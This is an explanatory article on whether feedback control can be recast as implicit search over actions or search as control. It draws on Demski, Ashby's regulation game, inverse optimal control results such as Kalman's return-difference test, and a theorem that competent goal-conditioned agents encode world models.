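# Whether feedback control reduces to implicit search over actions, or search to control

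## Search, control and the two claims of reduction

In the theory of agency and optimization, search and control are two ways a process can reach a good result. A search evaluates several options and outputs one of them. For example, a route planner searches when it compares the driving times of forty routes and displays the fastest. A controller acts on the world repeatedly in response to what it senses, and must deal with the effects of every action it takes. Cruise control holding a car at a steady speed is a controller, and so is a driver keeping the car in its lane. Much of the literature uses "selection" to mean the same thing as "search".

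Writers disagree about whether search and control are distinct. Some hold that a controller implicitly ranks its available actions and takes the best one, which would make control a hidden search. Others hold that search is itself a process steered toward good options, which would make it a kind of control. Both views have supporting constructions, and much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "reduces".

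A search's candidates are the options it can evaluate. A score is a number given to each candidate to rank it against the others, and a cost is a score for which lower is better. The basic notion in control is feedback, which means that a controller's action changes the world and the controller then senses the changed world. The feedback law is the rule that maps the sensed state to an action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act from rewards, call this rule a policy.

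Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, describes the textbook feedback loop. A reference r specifies the desired output. A sensor turns the actual output into a signal b, and a comparator subtracts b from r to get the error, e = r − b. The controller converts the error into a control signal u, in the simplest case by multiplying it by a constant, and u drives the system being controlled, called the plant. If G is the combined gain of controller and plant and the sensor is accurate, the output settles at G/(1 + G) times the reference, so a gain of 99 brings it to within one per cent of the reference. Such a loop can hold its output near the reference without measuring disturbances. It involves a target, a measurement, their difference and a correction, but no list of alternative corrections, so the idea that control is search needs an argument.

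### Simulated annealing and the missile

The distinction in its current form comes from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). His example of search is simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm. It constructs a candidate, such as one setting of a neural network's weights, and scores it, then makes a small random change and scores the result. Better candidates replace worse ones. A worse candidate sometimes replaces a better one too, which keeps the algorithm from getting stuck at the first local optimum it finds, but this happens less often as the run continues. At the end, the algorithm outputs a single candidate.

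Demski picks out four features. The algorithm can construct any candidate in the space directly, though it rarely has time to construct them all. It gets direct feedback on how good each candidate is, though getting that feedback may take substantial resources. A candidate's score does not depend on which candidates came before it. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way waste only computing time.

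His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which must keep turning sensor readings into movements of its steering surfaces until it hits or misses. It flies only one path, so it gets full feedback on only one outcome, too late to use. The partial feedback along the way, such as the heat source drifting left, is usually very informative. Each turn affects both the outcome and what the missile can still reach afterwards. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, describes a device that would turn the same task into a search. It can teleport its user to any point in space and back, so the user could try points until one contained the target.

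What "the space of possibilities" means in each case matters most for the question of reduction. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits, counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and expressing their share of all possible outcomes in bits. This is easy to set up for a search. If the output is the single best of 1,024 candidates, the share is one in 1,024, or ten bits, and a sceptic can score the candidates that the search skipped.

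The missile has no such list. To call its target small, one has to say what else could have happened. The alternatives might be every path its fins could physically have produced, the path of a missile with locked fins, or every point in the sky with equal weight, and each choice gives a different number. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this choice explicitly, by assuming a default distribution over outcomes, which one can read as what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Either way, the comparison is with counterfactual actions, which the controller could have taken but did not, and nobody observes where those would have led. Demski adds that the score may also be missing. A controller need not represent one, so an observer has to infer or supply it.

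Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, goes further and holds that counterfactuals exist only in models, and that an objectively defined search space therefore does too. Biological evolution seems to have a natural search space, the set of DNA sequences, but it has sampled only a small part of it. This weakens the contrast for evolution. It weakens it less for simulated annealing, because an unvisited candidate can be scored later with the same result, whereas the turns the missile did not take can no longer be tested.

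### An optimizer by definition

Demski was replying to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which examines when a trained system is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it physically runs, so its input-output behaviour is not enough to decide. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water.

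Demski agrees that the definition should exclude bottle caps, but he objects to its other exclusions. It also excludes thermostats with no internal search and plants (in the botanical sense), which achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent target written down in them. It would even exclude a guided missile that contains a simple model of where its target is, if the missile computes its steering from explicit formulae, though Demski is unsure whether actual missiles work this way. He wants to keep the word "optimization" for both search and control while treating them as very different in type. He admits that he has no precise formal statement of the difference, and the dividing lines he tries out later in the post leave him somewhat confused.

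It is also generally agreed that a controller can use search and that search can be used to find a controller. A chess program is a controller in its game against an opponent, because it has to play each game well and cannot take back its moves, but it chooses each move by searching through many continuations. Engineers often use search to find a controller, for example by training a neural network to steer a robot in a physics simulation. These cases do not establish either reduction, because the reduction claims cover all controllers, including those with no search module, and all searches, including the crudest.

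### The two claims

According to the claim that control reduces to search, the actions available to any controller in any state can be ordered so that the one its feedback law prescribes comes first, and to control is to output that top action. The ranking is implicit because the controller need not store or display it. Demski mentions an argument leaning this way, in which looking inside a controller for beliefs, goals and plans, or postulating them where it has none, is essentially viewing it as a search.

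According to the converse claim, that search reduces to control, every search is a controller of its own progress. Its state is the record of candidates evaluated so far and their scores, its actions are to evaluate another candidate or to stop and output one, and its feedback is the score of each candidate it evaluates. Demski accepts part of this claim, since he regards choosing what to evaluate next in a clever search as control. The two claims are compatible. If both held, any process of either sort could be described as search or as control, and the question would become what each description is useful for.

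This question matters for theories of agency because they address whether anything that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's inner structure. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, takes as a working hypothesis that this structure includes a module that identifies candidate actions and predicts their outcomes. If every controller already searched internally, much of that structure would follow without further argument, whereas Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, needs a proof to show that strong performance requires even a world model, meaning information from which the outcome of each action can be predicted.

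### Three meanings of "reduces to"

Ngo (2026) writes in *On Goal-Models* that a rocket on its way to a target keeps checking whether it is on track and adjusts, without calculating how good or bad it would be to miss in any given direction. Someone who believes that control reduces to search can still accept this description, because "control is search" has at least three readings.

On the redescription reading, one can describe a process of one kind in the vocabulary of the other and get every output right. The behavioural reading also requires that the process's behaviour, across all the situations in which one might observe it, settles which such description is correct. On the mechanism reading, the parts of the process carry out the steps in the description. Ngo's remark is about mechanism, and it leaves open whether one can redescribe the rocket as a search.

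Two systems can behave identically but work by different mechanisms. Altair notes that for any policy that performs well, there could exist a giant look-up table that pairs each sequence of observations with the same action. Such a table would produce the same behaviour without evaluating anything. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find a similar split in the debate about goals, where some researchers infer a system's goals from its behaviour and others probe its internal states. They conclude that neither method measures anything objective, and that an attribution of goals only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. If the same were true of search and control, reducing one to the other could only mean redescribing it.

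The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a simple feedback law for a thermostat with a target of 70°F, which turns the heater on if the temperature is below 70°F and off otherwise. This law can be redescribed as a search over two candidate actions, "on" and "off". The score of "on" is 70 minus the current temperature, the score of "off" is zero, and ties go to "off". At 65°F "on" wins by 5 to 0, and at 72°F "off" wins by 0 to −2. The top-scoring action is always the one the thermostat takes.

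Other scores work equally well. One gives 1 to whatever action the thermostat takes and 0 to the other. Hubinger and colleagues observe that this method arguably covers any system, even a brick. Another scores each action by how close to 70°F it actually leaves the room ten minutes later. In an ordinary house, all three scores rank the same action first, at least while the room is clearly too cold or too warm. The behavioural reading requires observations that distinguish between the scores.

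*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a suitable case, in which someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. At 65°F the score based on the room's actual later temperature now ranks "off" first, while the other two still rank "on" first. An existing thermostat will not adapt and keeps switching the device on, which rules out the first score but not the other two. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By that standard the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is, because designers who knew about the altered heater would probably have built the thermostat differently.

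On the mechanism reading, something inside the thermostat would have to treat "on" and "off" as alternatives, score each and select the one with the higher score. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a thermostat as keeping a setpoint and only comparing the current temperature against it. A defender of the mechanism reading therefore has to explain how a comparison between two temperatures could also be a comparison between two actions. Finding a cost function that fits the thermostat's behaviour does not explain this. Wentworth points out that an optimal controller might minimise an expected cost under some model of the system without explicitly representing that model or optimising over it.

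Hill climbing, about the simplest form of search, can serve as an example for the converse claim. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the score of x is −(x − 7)², which peaks at 7. The program starts at 3, where the score is −16. It evaluates both neighbours, 2 (score −25) and 4 (score −9), and moves to 4. It continues in the same way through 5 and 6 to 7, where the score is 0. Both neighbours of 7 score −1, so the program stops and outputs 7.

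This is easy to redescribe as control. The sensed state consists of the current position and the scores at that position and its neighbours. The available actions are a step left, a step right and a halt, and the feedback law is to step toward the higher score. The gain from moving to the better neighbour serves as the error. The program keeps moving while this gain is positive and halts when it is not.

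A single run of the program would not show that this description is correct, because a program that ignored the scores and walked from 3 to 7 on a fixed schedule would visit the same positions. Moving the peak to 1 would distinguish the two, since the hill climber would turn left and the scheduled program would not. But a program that scored all eleven numbers in order and then printed the best would also output 1, and only the order of its evaluations would distinguish it from the hill climber. The behavioural reading therefore depends on whether a search's "behaviour" means its output alone or the whole sequence of evaluations.

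The program's mechanism closely resembles feedback, since the code compares scores and changes a variable as a result, which affects the scores it compares next. It is harder to identify an outside world that this loop acts on. The program's position is a number in memory, which it could set back to 3 at any moment with almost no computation, while a controller cannot simply undo its effects on the world. Anyone who holds that hill climbing is control in the mechanism sense has to say what, in a run of this program, corresponds to the room that the thermostat heats.

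## Writing a feedback law as the best-scoring action

The case for treating control as search assumes that a controller had alternatives. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set those alternatives out in a table of letters and described regulation as a game between two players. The disturbance, D, moves first and picks a row. The regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome, and R wins if that letter is *a*.

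| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

With this table, R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. In a heated water bath, the rows would be events such as a cold draught or a flask dropped into the water, the columns would be heater settings, and the outcome a would be a temperature inside the permitted range.

The table gives the outcome of all three responses to each disturbance, so six of its nine entries describe actions not taken. An analyst who has the table can find the winning rule by searching each row for the outcome *a*. A machine that plays the game needs only the resulting three pairings of a disturbance with a response, and can win every round without the other six entries. Ashby defines the table as part of the external world, which the regulator cannot change, and the regulator as a mapping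 from disturbances to responses.

He gives an example of each situation. An observatory director preparing for a supernova, which he is unlikely to see twice in his life, has to consider where in the sky it might appear, whether it will come by day or by night, and which plates and filters would suit each case. He draws up a table and inspects it, which is a search. The water bath differs because its disturbances repeat. Suppose that each minute brings a draught, sunshine or a cold object, and that each has one correct response. A run of 400 such events can occur in 3⁴⁰⁰ different sequences, so planning for each sequence separately would require a table with 3⁴⁰⁰ rows. A machine that responds to each disturbance as it occurs needs only three pairings of disturbance and response to handle every sequence.

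A regulator needs enough different responses to limit the outcomes. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the minimum number for tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Suppose the rows are the moves of the disturbance D and the columns are the moves of the regulator R. If D has nine moves and R has three, R cannot narrow the outcomes to fewer than 9/3 = 3 kinds, because it must use a different column for each row to keep the outcome the same, and it has only three columns. The law does not require the regulator to compare its moves.

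In Ashby's account, selection occurs mainly when somebody makes the regulator. With three disturbances and three responses there are 27 possible rules, so picking the winning one is a selection of about 4.75 bits. The measure doesn't depend on how the selection is made, and Ashby treats a buyer choosing one of three radios, a designer choosing one of three circuits, and an owner turning a switch to one of three positions as abstractly the same. He also points out that the measure applies to the set of possibilities and not to the finished machine, so it can't be used to find how much design a machine contains without reference to what the machine might have been. In another of his examples, someone with a fluctuating mains voltage picks a stabiliser from a catalogue of three. The buyer makes one small selection after the manufacturer has done most of the selecting, and the device then corrects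 hundreds of fluctuations a second.

Ashby's book also uses "select" in a much looser sense. In the simplest case, a machine "selects" whenever it passes from one state to a particular next state. By that standard every deterministic machine selects at every step, and so does a falling stone. If "control is search" used this sense, it would be true of the stone as well. Ashby contrasts this loose sense with a machine in which one part keeps rejecting the states that another part settles into until an acceptable one comes up, which is much closer to what Demski means by search.

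### A score for every law

One can write any feedback law as a rule that picks the best-scoring action. If π(x) is the action the law prescribes in state x, we can score each action u as −(u − π(x))². The prescribed action scores zero and every other action scores less, so picking the best-scoring action means following the law. This score is the continuous version of the one that gives 1 to whatever the thermostat does and 0 to the alternative.

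The construction has a few mild conditions. The law must be deterministic, because if a controller chooses randomly between two actions, the score must rate them equally and something other than the score must select each with the right probability. If the controller has a memory, x must include its contents. The score should also have a single top action in each state, because a score that rates all actions equally is compatible with every law. The law need not perform well, since even one that steers a car off the road picks the top action under some score.

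A small example shows how much of the ranking this leaves open. Let x be a position on a line and let the controller shift it by u, so that x_next = x + u. The law is u = −x/2, which moves halfway to zero at each step. This law minimises the cost

(x + u)² + u²,

the squared distance from zero after the move plus the squared size of the move. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2(x + u) + 2u = 0, and hence u = −x/2. At x = 2 the best action is u = −1, with a cost of 2. Staying put (u = 0) costs 4, and going all the way to zero (u = −2) also costs 4. So according to this cost, the two actions are equally bad.

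A lopsided cost might add 2 for every unit by which u lies above −x/2 and 1 for every unit by which it lies below. At x = 2 the minimum is still at u = −1, but u = 0 now costs 2 and u = −2 costs 1. Swapping the two penalties makes u = 0 the better of the two. Minimizing any of the three costs gives u = −x/2 in every state, so no record of the controller's actions can show whether u = 0 ranks above, below or level with u = −2.

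For a finite list of n actions, (n − 1)! strict orderings share the same top action in any one state. For ten actions that is 362,880 orderings per state. Ashby's game has two such orderings for each row, and so eight for the whole table. If the analyst instead ranks outcomes, and each response inherits the rank of the outcome it would produce, only two strict rankings are left, one with b above c and one with c above b, because the same order of outcomes must apply in all three rows. But scoring by outcomes again requires the whole table, including the six entries that the regulator can do without.

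This representation shows that "control is search" is true of every deterministic law if it means only that the law can be redescribed as search. Showing this requires no facts about controllers. The law determines which action scores highest in each state, and whoever wrote the score chose everything else about it.

Someone who thinks that control really is a kind of ranking will say that distance plus effort gives a reason for moving halfway, while the lopsided cost only restates the answer, because −x/2 is written into it. That seems right, and it suggests a more demanding version of the claim, in which the score must be a cost that somebody could plausibly have wanted to reduce before knowing the law.

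### Kalman's test

Control theorists took up this version in the 1960s under the name of inverse optimal control. Optimal control ordinarily starts with a cost and seeks the feedback law that minimises it, whereas the inverse problem starts with the law and seeks the costs that it minimises. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took an optimal policy and its constraining equations as given, looked for the criteria that lead to that policy, and found methods of solution in some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman posed the problem for linear systems with quadratic costs. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) divides the problem into two questions: whether any cost of the permitted form makes the law optimal, and if so, which ones do.

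The permitted form of the score matters a great deal. Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x lists the state variables and u the control inputs. The score is the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future time, and lower is better. Q must be positive semi-definite, so that the state term is never negative, and R must be positive definite, so that any nonzero input adds to the score.

The simplest unstable plant, dx/dt = x + u, has one state variable, x, and one input, u. If u is zero, x grows exponentially, roughly as the tilt of a broomstick does when nobody is balancing it. Under the law u = −kx, the equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so any k above 1 brings the state back to zero.

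The cost is the integral of qx² + ru², with q at least 0 and r above 0. Starting from x = 1, the law with gain k produces x = e^(−(k−1)t), and its total cost is

(q + rk²) / (2(k − 1)).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k² − 2k − q/r = 0, and the root that stabilises the plant is

k = 1 + √(1 + q/r).

By the standard theory, no other stabilising control, linear or otherwise, beats this law. Since q/r cannot be negative, the square root is at least 1 and k is at least 2. (The value 2 itself belongs to q = 0, and it is optimal only if the controller has to bring the state to zero. Without that requirement it would be cheapest to do nothing and let x run away.)

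A gain of 3 corresponds to q/r = 3. With q = 3 and r = 1, the total cost from x = 1 is 3 for this law, compared with 3.5 for a gain of 2 and about 3.17 for a gain of 4. A gain of 1.5 also works as a controller, halving the deviation about every 1.4 units of time, but no choice of q and r makes it optimal. Its total cost is q + 2.25r, which is always higher than the total cost of a gain of 2, q/2 + 2r. This is true even when only effort counts, because the plant keeps pushing the state outward, so a gentler controller has to act for longer and uses more effort in total.

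In 1964 Kalman found a general test that separates the two cases, based on a quantity called the return difference. If the feedback loop is cut where the control signal enters the plant and a sine wave is fed in there, the wave passes through the plant and then the controller, and arrives at the other side of the cut with a different size and phase. The return difference is what went in minus what came back, for an input of size one. For a law u = −Kx it equals 1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B at frequency ω, where i is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix. Kalman proved that, for linear plants with one input and under mild technical conditions, a stabilising law is optimal for some cost of the permitted form exactly when its return difference has a magnitude of at least one at every frequency.

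In the example the return difference is 1 + k/(iω − 1), and its squared magnitude is

(ω² + (k − 1)²) / (ω² + 1) = 1 + (k² − 2k) / (ω² + 1).

For a stabilising gain, this is at least one exactly when k is at least 2, which agrees with the direct calculation. The term k² − 2k equals q/r. For k = 3, the magnitude is 2 for a constant signal and falls toward 1 as the frequency rises. For k = 1.5, it is 0.5 for a constant signal and rises toward 1 without reaching it. This shortfall corresponds to a cost with q/r = −0.75, which rewards distance from zero.

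The condition also matters to engineers who do not care about cost functions, because a large return difference indicates that feedback is suppressing disturbances. If a constant push d acts on the plant, the state settles at a distance of d/2 from zero with k = 3, and at 2d with k = 1.5. Without feedback, the plant has an unstable balance point at distance d. Feedback with k = 1.5 therefore stabilises the plant but makes it more sensitive to a constant push, and no controller that is optimal in Kalman's sense increases that sensitivity.

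This is a much better result for the claim that control is hidden search than the score in the previous section, because it rules some controllers out. Every gain between 1 and 2 gives a working controller that minimises no cost of the stated form, and a measurement on the loop can reveal this. A controller that does minimise such a cost acts as if it had searched all possible futures for the one with the lowest cost, but whether anything inside it carries out that search is a question about mechanism.

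However, the phrase "of the stated form" is a weakness, because Kalman's costs penalise only distance and effort. Suppose a passenger riding on this plant dislikes moving quickly but does not care how hard the motor works. The speed is dx/dt = x + u, so a reasonable cost is the integral of 0.25x² + (x + u)². Write c for k − 1, the rate at which the state returns to zero. From x = 1 the total cost is (0.25 + c²)/(2c), which is smallest at c = 0.5. This corresponds to a gain of 1.5, the law that failed Kalman's test. In general, a weight of (k − 1)² on squared distance makes any stabilising gain k optimal for the passenger. A law that fails the test therefore does not minimise any mixture of distance and effort, but someone could still have a sensible reason to build it.

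### Adding a cross term

Expanding the passenger's cost gives 1.25x² + 2xu + u². The middle term multiplies the state by the action, and Kalman's form does not allow such a cross term. The cost in the halfway example also has one, since (x + u)² + u² = x² + 2xu + 2u². A cross term is not in itself a reason to distrust a cost, because one appears whenever the cost depends on speed or on the next state.

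In 1973 Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler showed what happens if one admits them freely. With a cross term, every linear feedback law minimises some quadratic cost. For the law u = −kx, a suitable cost is the integral of

(u + kx)² = k²x² + 2kxu + u².

This cost is never negative, and it stays at zero only if the controller always follows the law. With several inputs, the corresponding cost is (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), where R can be any positive definite matrix. The argument does not use the plant, so each law has a total cost of zero under its own formula. This holds for k = 1.5, but also for k = 0.5, which lets the state diverge, and for k = −2, which drives the state outward.

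The expression is the score −(u − π(x))² with its sign reversed and its values added up over time. Widening the class of costs until every law minimizes one of them therefore leads back to the earlier construction, which needed no theory.

Saying that a controller minimises a cost is therefore informative only to the extent that the class of costs excludes some controllers. For the plant dx/dt = x + u, costs on distance and effort exclude every stabilising gain below 2. The passenger's costs on distance and speed allow every stabilising gain but still exclude the laws that fail to stabilise the plant. Quadratic costs with an unrestricted cross term exclude no linear controller, so saying that a linear controller minimises one of them adds nothing to saying that it is linear. To make an informative claim, one has to choose the class of costs before looking at the law, for reasons independent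 of the law.

On a given plant, the sensible costs and the tautological ones may rank the alternatives in the same way. Jean and Maslovskaya (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control Problem in the Non Autonomous Linear-Quadratic Case*, study problems with a fixed starting point, end point and duration. They prove that every cost in a broad quadratic class, cross terms included, has the same optimal paths as a cost of the form (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), where K is the stabilising feedback law that comes from the original cost. One can therefore rewrite a cost on distance and effort as a penalty for departing from the feedback law it produces.

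For the scalar plant with k = 3, the sensible cost is 3x² + u² and the tautological one is (u + 3x)². Along any path of the plant, 3x² changes at the rate 6x(x + u) = 6x² + 6xu. Adding this to the sensible cost gives 9x² + 6xu + u², which is (u + 3x)². Over a whole path, the two costs therefore differ only by the change in 3x² between the start and the end. If both ends are fixed, that difference is the same for every path, so the two costs rank all paths in the same order.

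The same identity shows what goes wrong with k = 1.5. Here (u + 1.5x)² equals u² − 0.75x² plus the rate of change of 1.5x², so removing the cross term leaves a cost that rewards distance from zero. Over an unlimited time, with no condition on where the state ends up, k = 1.5 does not minimise this cost, because a gain of 0.5 lets x grow and gives a total cost of minus infinity. Over a finite time, k = 1.5 is optimal only if a terminal cost of 1.5x² is added to cancel the reward for moving away from zero. Jameson and Kreindler also gave conditions for recovering a cost without a cross term, but Li and colleagues object that the resulting Q may be negative, as it is here, or may vary over time.

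Two costs can therefore look entirely different and still produce the same law. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this when costs accumulate over time and the plant is fixed, and recovers the earlier linear-quadratic results as a special case.

The plant has to stay the same because two costs with the same optimal gain on one plant can have different optimal gains on another. Suppose the plant becomes more unstable, with dx/dt = 2x + u. The optimal gain for 3x² + u² rises to 2 + √7, or about 4.65, while the optimal gain for (u + 3x)² is still 3. The sensible cost, 3x² + u², therefore predicts that a designer would raise the gain, and the tautological one does not. But a controller already built with a gain of 3 keeps that gain, and it still stabilises the new plant because 3 is greater than 2.

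### When the cost is unique

Fixing the class of costs in advance gives the claim content, but several costs in the class may still fit the same law. For example, multiplying a whole cost by a positive number leaves the optimal law unchanged. Researchers usually remove this freedom of scale by convention, such as by setting R to the identity matrix, but more than one cost may still fit after that.

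The answer is better when there is a deadline. Over a finite period the cost includes a final charge on the state at the end, with a matrix F, and the optimal gain changes as the deadline approaches. In the scalar plant it obeys

dk/dt = k² − 2k − q/r,

and at the deadline it equals F/r. With q/r = 3 and no final charge, the gain stays close to 3 while the deadline is far off and then drops to zero, because there is no longer any point in correcting an error that is about to stop costing anything. An observer who sees the gain reach zero learns that F is zero. The gain is falling at a rate of 3 at that moment, which gives q/r. Apart from the overall scale, the law determines the cost.

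With several inputs, R also contains the relative penalties on using different actuators. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which an observer can recover these penalties from the feedback matrix K(t) over the whole period. When Q and F are already known, which also fixes the scale, R is unique if and only if the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the period. Each row contains the gains for one actuator, so the condition fails when one actuator's commands are always the same combination of the others'. An observer with less data can still recover R from a single moment at which K(t) has full rank.

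The recovery fails, for example, with two identical motors on one shaft. Suppose the penalty on effort is u₁² + u₂². Dividing any given torque equally between the motors minimizes this penalty, so they always receive the same command, and the two rows of K(t) are the same. Now change the penalty to u₁² + u₂² + (u₁ − u₂)². The added term is zero when the commands are equal, so the optimal law does not change. The two penalties assign different values to running one motor alone, but the optimal law never does that, so the law cannot be used to determine which penalty produced it. Cao and colleagues explicitly describe the family of possible matrices R in such cases, and show that R cannot be unique if the actuators have redundant effects on the plant, as these motors do.

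This is the same kind of problem as the tie between u = 0 and u = −2, but much smaller. Once the class of costs is fixed, the values of the actions the controller takes constrain the values of those it never takes, and usually only a few directions remain undetermined. The ranking depends partly on the data and partly on the assumption that a quadratic cost with constant coefficients underlies them. Cao and colleagues assume from the start that the feedback matrix is optimal for such a cost, so their theorem identifies the cost if one exists but does not test whether one does.

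Li and colleagues address that earlier step for a finite period, with R fixed as the identity. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a feedback matrix to be optimal for some constant, positive semi-definite Q and F. If the matrix fails them, they compute the cost whose optimal law comes closest to the observed one. This is useful in robotics, where an engineer may want to copy a human movement approximately without a perfect theory of it. But such a procedure can also return a cost for a controller that is not optimal for any cost of the allowed form. For the gain of 1.5, the nearest gain that a cost on distance and effort can produce is 2. The fitted cost would have to be reported with the remaining error of 0.5, or the reader would wrongly conclude that the controller is optimal for it. The same caution applies in biology. Li and colleagues note the general hypothesis that living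 systems behave according to some criterion of optimality, and a fitted cost supports that hypothesis only if the fit could have been bad.

Jean and Maslovskaya start from different evidence. Their observer knows the optimal path between every pair of points for every length of time. For plants that do not change over time, they show that recovery of the cost is generically unique, meaning that the exceptions form a special set that a typical problem avoids. The exceptions have a product structure, in which the problem splits into parts that do not affect each other, such as two well-insulated rooms with separate heaters. If the errors in the second room and the effort of correcting them are both given five times the weight, the optimal law stays the same, because it never has to trade off one room against the other.

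Their result determines the rewritten cost, (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), uniquely up to scale. Many combinations of Q, R and a cross term lead to the same rewritten cost, and the observer cannot distinguish them using the paths. K is the stabilising feedback law. R adds new information because it specifies how heavily the cost penalises departures from the law in one direction compared with another. The observer can learn R because fixed end points sometimes force the controller off the law, and the departure it takes then depends on R. With only one actuator, though, R is a single positive number, so once the scale is fixed, the recovered cost contains no information beyond the law.

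## What a controller's choices reveal about the actions it did not take

Inverse optimal control infers a cost function from a known plant and feedback law. One can also infer how the plant responds to the controller's actions from a known goal and the controller's behaviour. If this works even for actions the controller never takes when pursuing its usual goal, its behaviour contains some of the information needed to search over those actions.

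Ashby's game shows how extra goals could help an observer. A regulator that only aims for outcome *a* answers disturbance 1 with β, so the observer learns one entry of that row. If the regulator can also aim for *b* or *c* on request, it answers with α or γ respectively. An observer who knows that it always succeeds can then fill in the whole row, and repeating the three goals for the other two disturbances reveals all nine entries of the table.

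In most environments an action has several possible outcomes, and no controller always succeeds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the argument for this harder case in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has finitely many states and actions, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. They define a world model as the full set of transition probabilities.

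The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a feedback law that takes a goal as a second input. The simplest goals require a particular state or action now, at the next step, or at some point in the future. Longer goals combine these in a fixed sequence, and a goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so the robot's first move is evidence about those likelihoods.

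Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, and nothing about its training, its architecture or the rationality of its preferences. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve, where δ is the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, an agent meets this requirement if it succeeds 45% of the time where the best policy succeeds 50%.

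### Finding the switch

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.2 at each push. An observer who does not know this number tells the robot to raise its left or right arm and then push the door ten times, returning to it after each push. The robot succeeds if it raised its left arm and the door opens at most k times, or if it raised its right arm and the door opens more than k times. Raising an arm has no effect on the door, so the choice of arm is purely a bet on which result is more likely.

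| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.893 | right |
| 1 | 0.376 | 0.624 | right |
| 2 | 0.678 | 0.322 | left |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.121 | left |

The observer raises k from zero and records the value k* at which the robot first switches to its left arm. Here k* = 2, and the recovery algorithm estimates the probability as (k* − ½)/10 = 0.15. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 20, and the estimate is 0.195. Only the first action matters, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

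The procedure can miss rare outcomes. If the door opened with probability 0.02, ten pushes would probably all fail, so the robot would raise its left arm at every k. The observer would then estimate the probability as zero, as it would for any true value below about 0.067. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at k = 2, giving an estimate of 0.015. An agent that is competent only at short goals therefore need not distinguish an action that rarely works from one that never does.

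A less competent agent may switch at slightly the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, the robot may bet on a result that is at least half as likely as the alternative. At k = 1 it may already raise its left arm, because 0.376 is more than half of 0.624. It must raise its right arm at k = 0 and its left at k = 2. The estimate is then either 0.05 or 0.15.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the general bound. For any depth n above 1, the policy determines an estimate of each transition probability p with an error of at most

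√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, because the first action counts as one sub-goal and each push adds two. For the sticky door and an optimal agent, the bound is about 0.13 for ten pushes and 0.04 for a hundred. The proof uses the slightly simpler estimate k*/n, where n is the number of pushes. For any fixed δ below 1, the bound goes to zero as the depth grows. So even an agent that does much worse than the best policy must encode accurate probabilities, provided it stays within the same δ on very long goals.

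### Testing the procedure

For their experiments, Richens and colleagues used a simpler version in which the agent bets on a run of successes against a run of failures. For example, the robot might bet on whether the next push will open the door or the next s pushes will all fail, and its first action again shows which it chose. At s = 7 the run of failures is slightly more likely, at 0.210 against 0.2. At s = 8 its probability falls to 0.168, and an optimal robot switches to betting on success. The observer can conclude that the probability of a push opening the door is between about 0.188 and 0.203. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals offering only two such sequences are enough to recover every transition probability, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

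The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The experimenters trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of data, ranging from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For the agents with 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, then stayed there up to depth 600. For the agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155.

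The errors that remain at great depth probably come from the agents, not the procedure. An even spread of 10,000 steps over the 100 combinations of state and action gives each about 100 trials. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.2, an estimate from 100 trials would typically be off by about 0.03, close to the error that remained.

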